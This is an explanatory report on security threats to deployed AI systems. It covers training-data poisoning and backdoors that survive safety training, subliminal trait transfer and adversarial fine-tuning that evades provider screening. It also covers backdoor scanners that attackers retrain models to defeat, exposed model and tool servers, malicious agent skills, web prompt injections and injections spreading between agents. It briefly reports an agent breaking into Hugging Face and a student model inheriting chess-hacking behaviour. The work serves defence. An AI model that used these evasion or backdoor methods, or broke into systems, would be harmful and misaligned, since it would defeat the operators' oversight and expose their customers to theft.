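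A retailer therefore can't rely on a large data set to dilute a few poisoned examples. If it trains on old customer mail, strangers have written part of its training data. But the poisoned examples in these experiments contained harmful answers as well as triggers, and a customer writes only the request. The retailer should worry more about who can edit the replies or the finished data set.

More complex backdoors may need more examples than these experiments used, since producing gibberish is a much simpler behavior than paying a particular stranger. The largest model was also small by current standards. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They planted another simple backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and then continued training on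 clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

A human attacker could already write 250 documents, which takes no special ability. A more capable agent would have an advantage in the harder steps of getting material into a developer's data and making a useful behavior last.

### Backdoors that outlast safety training

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied how well backdoors last in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to behave helpfully in most contexts and harmfully in others. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes one innocuous trigger they used, the current year in the model's instructions.

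The researchers then applied the usual safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training meant to remove unsafe behavior. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoors harder to detect, because the models learned to recognize their triggers more accurately and so misbehaved less often in tests.

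The models Hubinger and colleagues tested are now old, and the backdoors were not planted through a few documents in a huge collection of web text. Their results are therefore compatible with the gradual weakening that Souly and colleagues saw. But a company that downloads a model can't assume that a round of safety training will remove any backdoor. A date is a particularly awkward trigger, since a model that passes every test this year could start misbehaving in January.

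### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some risky training data contains nothing suspicious. Companies often build a narrow system by having a large model write training examples for a small one, which is called distillation. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide recommends it for getting similar performance on a specific task at lower cost.

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that training one model on another's outputs can transfer more than the task. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of numbers. Then they trained a "student" model on the numbers. The numbers never mentioned the animal, but the student often picked up the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found this effect, called *subliminal learning*, reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed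 it in Qwen2.5-7B.

The main condition is that the teacher and student start from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in the original experiments. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If two models start with the same weights, under suitable conditions, training one to imitate the other's output moves its weights in a similar direction, even when the output has nothing to do with the trait.

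Later experiments show that this condition matters a great deal, though it is not strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of trials on small models. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any comparison model taught by an unbiased teacher. The median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

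*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger test. Researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that they had told to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in only a few percent. Preferences may pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through filtered text.

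Dubiński and colleagues tried traits that an attacker might care about, unlike a harmless fondness for cats. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student that learned only from the teacher's number sequences then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by hacking the game. Its student tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training.

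In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which hold more information than the text alone. A company that has only the text would probably see weaker effects. Dubiński and colleagues also used these traits as stand-ins for more dangerous ones, such as secret loyalty to someone, which are hard to produce and measure reliably. It is therefore unclear whether a misaligned agent could pass its goals to narrow systems by writing their training data.

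Filtering the training data can't do much about this, because the number lists contain nothing objectionable. The retailer could instead use only a teacher that it would trust with the payment key, preferably one from a different model family than the student, though using a different family is less reliable when the training data is ordinary prose.

### What a fine-tuning service can check

A fine-tuning endpoint accepts training data from customers the provider barely knows. Providers can screen the data for harmful material, but research since 2024 has shown that screening each item separately is not enough.

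*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an attack that Halawi and colleagues reported in 2024. The attack disguised the harmful training examples, so content filters flagged none of them. The fine-tuned model looked safe in ordinary tests and gave harmful answers only to requests disguised in the same way.

That training data still looked strange, and a monitor for strange text could catch it. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) then demonstrated an attack in which every training example, and every later exchange with the model, was natural and harmless by itself. The attack got past OpenAI's screening and the researchers' own stronger monitors, which did catch earlier attacks. The researchers conclude that a defender who checks items only one at a time can't stop such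 attacks. A more accurate filter would not help, because no single item is harmful.

The researchers designed their attack to extract forbidden information and tested it with multiple-choice questions. They did not use it to hijack another company's agent, but a retailer that counts on its provider to notice poisoned training data relies on the same kind of screening.

Egler and colleagues instead examined the whole fine-tuning job. They gave an AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, the training data and the model from before and after training, and asked it to rate the risk. They ran 20 audits on each of eight kinds of attack and five harmless fine-tuned models. The table shows the share of audits that caught an attack, depending on what the auditor could use.

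| What the auditor could use | Caught with 1% false alarms | Caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Its own questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All of the above | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| All of the above, with tests adapted to the suspected attack, summaries of the full data set and a tool for running code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

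The auditor did badly when it could only question the models, because it didn't know what to ask. With the training data, it could guess at the attack and then test the guess. It had the most trouble with subliminal learning, where the data contains almost no clues.

A detection rate of 56.2% would not stop a determined attacker. Someone who made three independent attempts from separate accounts would have about an 82% chance of getting through at least once. If one in 1,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious and the false-alarm rate were 1%, an auditor checking 10,000 jobs would catch five or six of the ten malicious ones and wrongly flag about 100 honest customers. The 1% rate is itself uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models.

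Better auditors should improve these numbers. Combining ten audits under a supervising agent caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. The auditor could also decode disguised data in ways earlier models could not, and today's models are far more capable than Sonnet 4. But a more capable attacker can prepare data that confuses the auditor or contains instructions addressed to it. Egler and colleagues failed to distract their own auditor, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

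Other audits focus on the finished model. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents a method meant to identify which of a model's tasks someone has poisoned. In one test, it identified the right task in 15 of 16 successfully poisoned Llama models and flagged none of 18 clean ones. This detection rate is much better than the previous one, but the two are not directly comparable because this problem is narrower.

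Providers combine several checks. Microsoft screens the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity level. It then tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI also tests finished models, and these tests can be unpredictable. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a model had failed after training on a data set that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had since issued an update to fix the problem.

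OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI, organizations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, and it will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14. Microsoft (2026), by contrast, was still expanding its service in April.

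Closing a fine-tuning endpoint prevents any attacker, however capable, from using it. But some customers will probably fine-tune open-weight models themselves instead, and no provider will screen their data.

### File formats, malware scans and signatures

A downloaded model consists of weights and the code that runs them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the code, which is ordinary malware, from tampering with the weights. Several common defenses work against only one of the two.

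*Safe file formats* protect against code hidden in model files. Some older formats allow a model file to contain a program that runs as soon as someone loads it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a file of this kind that gave an outsider remote access to the machine. A safe format, such as safetensors, holds only the weights and a description of their layout, so even a more capable attacker can't hide a program in it, though it may find a flaw in the software that reads the file. The retailer can easily enforce this defense across a whole fleet by refusing every other format, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights.

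*Malware scanning* is a reasonable second check on any remaining code, such as the packages that run the model. It is a weaker protection than a safe format because scanners have to recognize harmful code. Harmful model packages have already got past a sharing platform's scanner, and an agent that writes good software can presumably write new malware. Scanning will probably become less useful as attackers improve.

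A *digital signature* lets the retailer check that a file is exactly the one its publisher signed. If someone broke into the hosting site and changed the model, the check would fail. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, investigators had to verify that it had not altered any public ones. Even a more capable attacker can't forge a sound signature, but it may be able to steal the publisher's signing key or change the model before the publisher signs it.

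The signature also shows who published the file, but not whether the model behaves well. A publisher can sign a backdoored model deliberately, or without knowing that its training data contained 250 poisoned documents.

*Provenance records* list the base model, the data and the changes that led to the finished model. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lets a customer verify such a record when an outside company does the training. The customer computes a digital fingerprint of the data set. The provider then records fingerprints at each stage of training, and the customer checks a sample of them. In one setup, this had a 97.8% chance of revealing that the provider had altered some of the data. For most kinds of tampering, the design rules out false alarms because a fingerprint either matches or does not.

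Checking a sample takes much less work than proving that the whole training run was correct, the remedy that Goldwasser and colleagues considered for the bank in their example. Like a signature, though, the check can't detect whether the customer's own data was already poisoned, because the records will correctly confirm that the provider used that data.

Good records of where each model came from may help a fleet operator most after something goes wrong. If someone discovers a backdoor in a popular base model, the operator can use the records to quickly find which of its thousand systems came from that model, instead of investigating every system separately. The records should identify the exact file in use, since a compressed or merged version can differ from the model whose name it carries.

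### Scanners that look for backdoors

Checking that a model file has a safe format and a valid signature does not examine the weights. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for open-weight models, designed to detect a backdoor without prior information about what it does or what triggers it.

The scanner relies on three traits of backdoored models. They tend to memorize the examples that created the backdoor, and will often reproduce parts of them when given only the markers that normally begin a conversation. They also process the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, which changes how they work internally. A partial or slightly wrong version of the trigger often still works, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. It extracts text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how much they act like triggers.

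AI News reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and none of 13 clean models. That is impressive for a method that needs no advance knowledge of the backdoor. However, 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

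Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write different insecure code each time is harder to reconstruct, though the first results were promising. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a retailer that rents a model through a provider can't use it. It also can't repair a model, so a retailer that finds a backdoor has one main option, which is to discard the model.

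Backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase may be a bigger problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 text samples from the model to see whether it would leak its training examples, and only one related to the backdoor. They tested only this premise of Microsoft's method, not the complete scanner, and they were proposing a method of their own. Still, an attacker who knows how the scanner works has an obvious reason to use a topic or situation as the trigger instead of a phrase.

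*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes another scanner and shows more directly what happens when the attacker adapts. The scanner compares a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted base model and a few clean variants. It never runs the suspect model, which is an advantage if the model might do something harmful. On two small models, it correctly named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

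Khilar then trained eight models to evade this test. The scanner failed on all eight, while their backdoors still worked perfectly and their normal accuracy did not change. Nasr and colleagues had similar results when they attacked twelve defenses. If a scanner is public, a capable agent can run it on a model it has tampered with and revise the model until the scanner detects nothing.

Weight analysis may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites research in which a related method separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only somewhat better than chance at 7 billion.

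Scanners may have better prospects against an outsider who can only poison the training data than against a dishonest company that supplies the finished model. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument that poisoned data can install a backdoor only if the backdoor is fairly easy to learn, and that a defender with the weights should then be able to reconstruct it.

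### Testing the version that actually runs

Developers usually test a model at full precision, but operators often run a compressed version that stores each weight with fewer digits. Compression can change the model's behavior, and an attacker can exploit this. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) studied adapters, which are small files of weight changes that customize a larger model. The tampered adapters passed an audit at full precision and misbehaved only once the model was compressed.

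Comparing each adapter's behavior before and after compression exposed the tampering, with few false alarms on harmless adapters. A little extra training in compressed form on trusted examples then reduced the attacks' success rate to about 6% or less on all three test tasks. The operator needs such examples and has to repeat the repair for every configuration it uses.

Retesting is worthwhile even if nobody is attacking, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, as Egler and colleagues note. After every round of training, merge, compression or change of supplier, an operator should therefore repeat its tests on the version customers will use. This is easier with a narrow system because the retailer can write tests for the few things its refund agent should do. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 in January 2027, so a retailer that fine-tuned it will have to test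 a replacement soon.

However, tests reveal only the behavior they trigger, and a capable attacker can choose a trigger that no tester would think of. Least privilege and a payment cap limit the damage from a backdoored agent just as they do from a fooled one. But if all thousand agents run on the same altered model, an attacker could collect $50 from each on the same day, so the retailer also needs a limit on what the whole fleet can pay out.

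## Exposure and attacks observed in deployed systems

The experiments described so far used systems that researchers had built or tampered with. Other researchers study systems in ordinary use by scanning the internet for machines that accept connections from anyone, searching public registries for malicious software, and collecting attacks that people have tried. Finding an unprotected server shows *exposure*, meaning that an outsider could reach it, but not that anyone has hijacked it or that it holds anything worth taking. Many of the counts also come from companies that sell security products, which benefit when the problem looks large.

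### Model servers open to strangers

A retailer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines needs software, such as the popular program Ollama, to load the model and answer requests. If the retailer leaves an Ollama server reachable from the internet without a login, strangers can send requests to the model and use the retailer's computing power.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan by SentinelOne and Censys, both of which sell security products. The scan recorded 7.23 million observations of Ollama servers at 175,108 distinct hosts in 130 countries. According to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*, 48% of the hosts supported tool calling, which lets a model request actions such as running code. This figure does not measure how many had valuable tools connected.

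A simple search finds far fewer servers than the 175,108 counted by SentinelOne and Censys. In September 2025, the security group Cisco Talos found 1,139 Ollama servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) repeated the search in April 2026 and found more than 25,000. Shodan had become better at recognizing Ollama by then, so some of the increase is probably not real growth. SentinelOne and Censys scanned repeatedly, averaging about 41 observations per host, so their count also includes servers that were online only briefly. This may explain part of the gap between their count and Shodan's.

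The highest estimate, about 300,000 exposed servers, comes from Cyera, another security company, which disclosed a serious flaw in Ollama on May 5, 2026. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) explains that the flaw let anyone read a server's memory without logging in. That memory could contain access keys, the operator's instructions to the model and other users' conversations. An attacker could therefore get a payment key from an exposed server without manipulating the model.

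Ollama's developers had released a fix on February 25, ten weeks before the disclosure. Owners who routinely installed updates were protected before most people knew about the flaw, but it isn't clear how many did. The exposed servers have many owners, and SentinelOne and Censys found them on 4,032 separately run networks, so no single operator can fix or disconnect them all. Because the servers run the same software, one flaw can affect all of them at once, as with the thousand identical systems in the earlier calculation.

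### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

The refund agent needs connections to the order database, the payment service and the mail server. Developers can write each connection separately or use the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that gives AI applications a common way to use outside tools. The retailer puts an MCP server in front of its database, and any compatible agent can then list the server's tools and call them. These calls can query databases, run commands or use other companies' services (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

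If the MCP server doesn't check who is calling, an attacker can bypass the refund agent and look up customers' orders directly. Training the agent's model to resist hostile instructions would not help, because the attacker never interacts with the model. The MCP specification recommends OAuth 2.1, a standard login method, but makes authentication optional.

SiliconANGLE reports that in December 2025 the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 MCP servers on the public internet with no authorization controls. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports 12,520 reachable MCP services on April 28, 2026, and more than 21,000 by May 6. The difference between the Bitsight and Censys figures doesn't measure growth, because Bitsight counted only servers without authorization controls, while Censys counted every service it could reach. Censys' later figure also partly reflects more scanning,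 since it had started looking only on April 24.

In the undated study *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg reports that Knostic, which sells security products, located 1,862 servers with Shodan and its own software, then checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their internal tools to anyone who asked. If those 119 were a random sample, then very likely fewer than 3% of the servers protected their lists. But a search that identifies servers by their responses tends to miss those that reject requests from unknown users. A server may also list its tools publicly but require a login to run them.

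Zhou, Zhang and colleagues probed 7,973 working MCP servers for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026) and found that many offered tools without authentication. A missing login is not always a mistake, because some servers are meant to be public, such as one that searches a product's documentation, but it is much harder to justify on a server that reads customers' records.

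Someone is already searching the internet for exposed AI systems. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which monitors attacks on the internet, examined 14 days of logs from one small web host with a few low-traffic sites. Besides the usual automated probes, it found systematic searches for MCP servers, AI assistants' configuration files and open model servers. The machine ran none of these and had nothing to attract a targeted attack, so the searcher was probably trying a very large number of machines. The logs show no hijacking, but operators probably can't count on an exposed server going unnoticed.

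### Malicious models and agent skills

An attacker who can't reach a system from outside may get its operator to install something harmful, such as a tampered model file or a malicious add-on for agents. Researchers have counted the malicious add-ons more thoroughly than the tampered files.

Many agents can install *skills*, which are packages of written instructions, often with code, for a particular job. The retailer might add one that teaches its agent to read shipping labels. A malicious skill can attack through code that runs on the machine or through text that instructs the model. Unlike a customer's email, a skill is also something the operator chose to trust.

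*Do Not Mention This to the User* (February 2026) examined 98,380 skills, ran the suspicious ones in isolation to observe their behavior, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. Most of the 157 combined several harmful techniques, with an average of about four each. The true number of malicious skills may be higher, since a skill can behave well during testing.

By June, *MalSkillBench* (2026) had collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Most of them (607) offered a harmless-looking task but required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The paper concludes that the collection reflects a few large campaigns. Most of the harm was familiar, such as stolen credentials and data.

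A retailer could block nearly all of these 607 skills, without having to recognize them as malicious, by using ordinary software to stop its agents from installing anything that staff have not approved. This would not stop the less common skills that *MalSkillBench* describes as rewriting the agent's identity and goals, because those work through text alone. They are also the closest of these attacks to what a misaligned agent might want, since they make the system itself serve someone else.

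Counting malicious skills can understate the danger, because a legitimate skill can have more access than it needs. *Beyond Maliciousness* (October 2026) argues for measuring harmful intent and exposure separately. It cites a study by Nöther and colleagues in which most of 473 popular skills had some configuration that would carry out a malicious action. The researchers searched for such configurations, so their result doesn't describe how the skills behave when first installed. But a capable attacker would search for them too, and it doesn't need to publish a malicious skill if the retailer has already installed a useful one with too much access.

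### Hostile instructions on the web

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 on prompt injections it had seen on real websites. One was the first attempt it had observed to evade an AI system that reviews advertisements. An ad reviewer is a typical narrow system because it reads what strangers submit and makes one kind of decision. Unit 42's article opens with a warning, apparently addressed to AI readers, not to follow the commands it reproduces.

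A web page with hidden instructions is evidence of an attempted attack. Proving harm also requires finding a system that read the page and followed the instructions, and usually only the system's operator has the records to do that.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count of attempts. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then excluded tutorials, news articles and other innocent uses. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. The pages belonged to 285 hosts, or about one in 87,000 of those searched.

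The researchers also used Censys and Shodan to find injections that the crawl had missed, which brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates. A search for known phrases mostly finds attacks that use them, so the count could completely miss a capable agent that wrote each injection afresh and avoided the usual wording.

Many of these injections were not attempts to hijack anything valuable. Website owners had placed about 81% of the injections in the crawl on their own sites. Across the whole collection, around 4,000 were meant to protect content from AI systems and around 3,000 to identify automated visitors. The most common template was a request for random numbers. However, about 1,500 were meant to manipulate reputations, for example by telling a model to treat one page as the only reliable source on a subject. Others targeted hiring systems and customer-support agents.

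About 2,300 of the injections in the crawl came from people posting on sites that others run. Of these, 220 were in comments on forums, blogs or social media, and the rest were in content such as job postings. These 2,300 injections are the closest to a hostile email sent to the refund agent, because the author uses a channel that someone else opened to the public. The crawl doesn't measure how many such emails exist. Google's search for injections has a similar limit. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the search used a collection of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, which included blogs and forums but not social media.

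Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections in the laboratory, running 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized pages containing them. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, such as the markings that distinguish a heading from a hidden comment, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Operators can use this result by keeping a page's structure when they pass it to a model. But the instructions in this test were crude, and nobody had adapted them to the models tested. The experiments with adaptive attackers found much higher success rates and are a better guide to what a capable agent could do. The web study is more useful for measuring what people were already trying in 2025. It found many attempts, few of them sophisticated.

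### LiteLLM and the code around the model

Some attacks on AI systems don't involve a hostile prompt. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Such packages are good places to steal credentials because programs commonly give them their access keys for each model provider. A retailer may depend on LiteLLM without knowing it if other software the retailer installed uses the package.

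Owners of Ollama servers were safest if they installed the February update immediately, but when an attacker has tampered with a new release, the operators who update fastest are the first victims. An operator can reduce both risks by installing urgent security fixes quickly and waiting a few days to install other new versions while the public examines them. This works only if the operator has a list of the packages that each system uses, including indirect dependencies.

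In an attack like this, a more capable agent's advantage over a human attacker could be largest after the theft. A person with thousands of stolen keys has to work out what each one gives access to, while an agent can run many copies of itself to test and use the keys in parallel. Keys that expire quickly would give the agent less time to do this.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The hackers misused one of Binance's AI tools, and this is probably the largest theft in which attackers are known to have misused a company's AI system.

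*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarizes Binance's report on a theft that took the hackers several months. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a tampered program through a malicious search advertisement. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. In September, a second engineer interviewed for a fake job and downloaded a malicious "assignment" onto a work computer.

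On October 20, the hackers used that second computer to reach an internal AI tool, then used the tool to take over the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer. The first engineer's computer held a token, a kind of digital key, that could be used to deploy software. Nine days later, the hackers used stolen credentials to deploy their own software and began moving money.

Neither Muncaster nor *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (The Korea Times, 2026), which carries Reuters' account, explains how the AI tool gave the hackers access to the other computers. The hackers may have manipulated the tool's model with hostile instructions. Or the tool may have accepted their commands because they came from a genuine employee's computer, in which case training the model to resist injection would probably not have helped. In either case, the tool fits the description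 of a confused deputy if it could reach computers that the second engineer could not.

People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that AI is making hacking much easier (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Security experts reportedly believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people (Constantin, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, 2026). But Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that only the use of the victim's own AI was new, and that every other step was conventional and needed no model (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*).

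Zhao and Segal are mostly talking about different things. The hackers may well have used AI to write the recruiter's messages, but the published steps of the attack don't establish this, and fake job interviews are an old technique. Binance's own account, by contrast, includes the misuse of its tool. It is unclear whether the hackers needed the tool, because they already controlled one engineer's computer and might have found another way to the rest. Futurism's headline (Landymore, 2026) went further and blamed employees' "vibe coding", which means letting AI write software with little checking. But the steps that Muncaster and Reuters describe depend on malicious downloads and stolen credentials, which do not require anyone to be coding with AI.

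Binance had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If those attacks were comparable to this one, Binance stopped about 98% of the 58, and the one that succeeded cost billions. A misaligned agent could presumably make many more than 58 attempts in a year. The theft also shows the risk of letting an employee or tool keep access between tasks. If the deployment token had worked only during an approved release, the hackers would have needed another way to deploy their software.

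### Official guidance and actual practice

Official advice on protecting these systems is fairly consistent. Under the privilege rule in David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, an AI tool handling a request from the second engineer's computer should have been able to do only what that engineer could. The hackers would still have controlled that computer, but the tool would not have helped them reach the other two.

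Khodayari and colleagues note that OWASP, a security nonprofit, advises developers to treat outside content as untrusted and to filter it for known injection patterns. Filtering would catch many of the repetitive injections now on the web, though adaptive attackers got past the filters in the earlier experiments.

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has concentrated on testing. Its experiments with newly developed attacks, described earlier, show why operators should test their agents against attackers who adapt. But an MCP server that requires no authentication can leak data even if the agent does well in such tests, so operators should first check which of their systems accept unauthenticated requests. They can do this with the same scanning services that researchers use.

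Researchers scanning from outside can learn little about whether operators keep a full inventory of their AI systems, limit permissions or record what each agent does. An operator can follow all the advice about logins and still give every agent the same master key. The Binance theft gives an unusually clear view of one internal practice, how quickly an operator can revoke access. The first transfers took four minutes. Binance received an internal alert and tried to suspend withdrawals, but this could not stop every unauthorized transfer. The company had to build new procedures to revoke the permissions the hackers had obtained. Money was still leaving nearly four hours after the theft began. Binance eventually froze about $2.85 billion.

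An AI agent could probably move at least as fast as those hackers, so if staff have to work out how to revoke credentials during an attack, they will usually be too late. The retailer could practice by pretending that an attacker controls one refund agent and timing how long it takes to cancel every credential the agent can use. Segal suggests another inexpensive measure, promising employees in advance that they won't be punished for reporting a suspicious download, even if they were interviewing for another job. Without that promise, the first person to know that something is wrong has a good reason not to report it.

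## Attacks that pass from one agent to another

The hackers who robbed Binance began with one engineer's computer and used an internal AI tool to reach two more. An attacker who hijacks one agent may be able to move through a fleet in a similar way, because agents send each other messages, start each other's tasks and often share accounts. Limiting the power of agents that deal with the public doesn't help much if they can get a more powerful agent to act for them.

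### Why an agent accepts another agent's messages

Suppose the retailer satisfies the Rule of Two by splitting its refund agent into a mail agent, which writes refund requests, and a payment agent, which carries them out without seeing the email. If the payment agent treated those requests as suspiciously as a stranger's email, honest customers would have trouble getting refunds.

A developer who trains an agent to follow an instruction hierarchy still has to decide where other agents' messages rank in it. If a payment agent treats them as user requests, it will tend to obey whatever a hijacked mail agent writes, but if it treats them as mere data, it may ignore requests that it should carry out.

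Messages between agents also often go unchecked. Operators usually filter text where it enters from outside, and *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) points out that these filters don't cover what agents send each other. In the paper's example, a compliance agent reads a tool's output that contains an instruction to approve everything. It sends an approval to the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work and collects the results, and the orchestrator passes the approval on without rechecking it. By then the hostile text may be gone. The retailer's payment agent would receive only a refund request in the usual format.

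An attacker can sometimes succeed without manipulating the powerful agent's model. Ordinary software may start that agent whenever a trusted account posts a certain comment, regardless of why the account posted it. Or the public agent may hold credentials that give it direct access to the other agents' data. In 2026, researchers found an example of each in products that companies were already using.

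### How far instructions spread in the laboratory

In 2024, Lee and Tiwari showed that a malicious prompt can copy itself from one agent to another like a computer virus. According to Paul and Nandy's summary of that work, a single compromised agent can pass the prompt to every agent it communicates with. The connections between agents therefore limit how far such a prompt can spread.

Paul and Nandy built a system of six agents that analyzed companies' financial filings, and measured how often 14 types of attack succeeded against it, using 50 hostile texts for each type. An attempt counted as successful if it got an agent to do something outside its permitted job. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, by how the attack entered and which defense the system had.

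| Defense | User's input | Tool output | Another agent's message | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Screening of text entering or leaving each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
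| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Agents obeyed hostile messages from other agents less often than they obeyed hostile tool output, so the experiment doesn't show that models trust other agents more than any other source. Limiting tools by role left the 31% figure unchanged but stopped fooled agents from using other roles' tools.

The 31% is probably too high as an average and too low as a worst case. For each type of attack, Paul and Nandy reported only the highest success rate among three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), and newer models resist familiar attacks much better. However, the final set of attack texts was fixed. The researchers had revised texts that failed in early rounds, but they acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better.

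The paper's exact figures may also be unreliable. The four types of attack that used messages between agents account for 200 attempts, but a 2.8% success rate would mean 5.6 successes, which is not a whole number. Either the researchers ran more attempts than they describe, or some of the numbers are estimates. The paper also reports an overall success rate of 4.2% with all four defenses, but weighting the last row of the table by the number of attack types gives 3.2%.

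The large effect of signing messages is harder to interpret. A digital signature lets the payment agent's software check that a request came from the mail agent and reject forgeries. Paul and Nandy attribute the result to the fact that injected text can't forge a signature. But if a hostile email hijacks the mail agent, that agent's own software may sign whatever the agent writes next, so the attacker doesn't need to forge anything. Their design also records which agents contributed to a message, which might help expose the hostile source. Even so, the 2.8% figure is probably a better guide to attacks that forge messages than to attacks that hijack the sender.

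Small changes in these rates can greatly affect how far an attack spreads. Like a disease, an attack tends to grow if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. At 31%, this happens once each hijacked agent sends the instructions to four others (4 × 0.31 = 1.24), while at 2.8% it takes 36. The calculation assumes that each recipient gets one message and that outcomes are independent. An attacker that can send each recipient many messages needs fewer recipients, and the same text may hijack all of a thousand copies of one model.

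A much smaller set of experiments found less spread. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, put three agents running on a small Llama 3 model in a group chat and gave one of them a secret. Attempts to extract the secret mostly failed. In one run the agent revealed it, but the other two didn't repeat it. This result is only weakly reassuring, because a leaked secret, unlike a self-copying prompt, contains no instruction to pass it on.

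Qiao and colleagues also built a root agent that passed requests to specialized agents, one of which held a secret key. A single request for the key failed in all five runs, but repeating the request up to 15 times worked in three of five. The agents were small and there were few runs, but repeating a request seems to help an attacker even when the request has to pass through another agent to reach the target.

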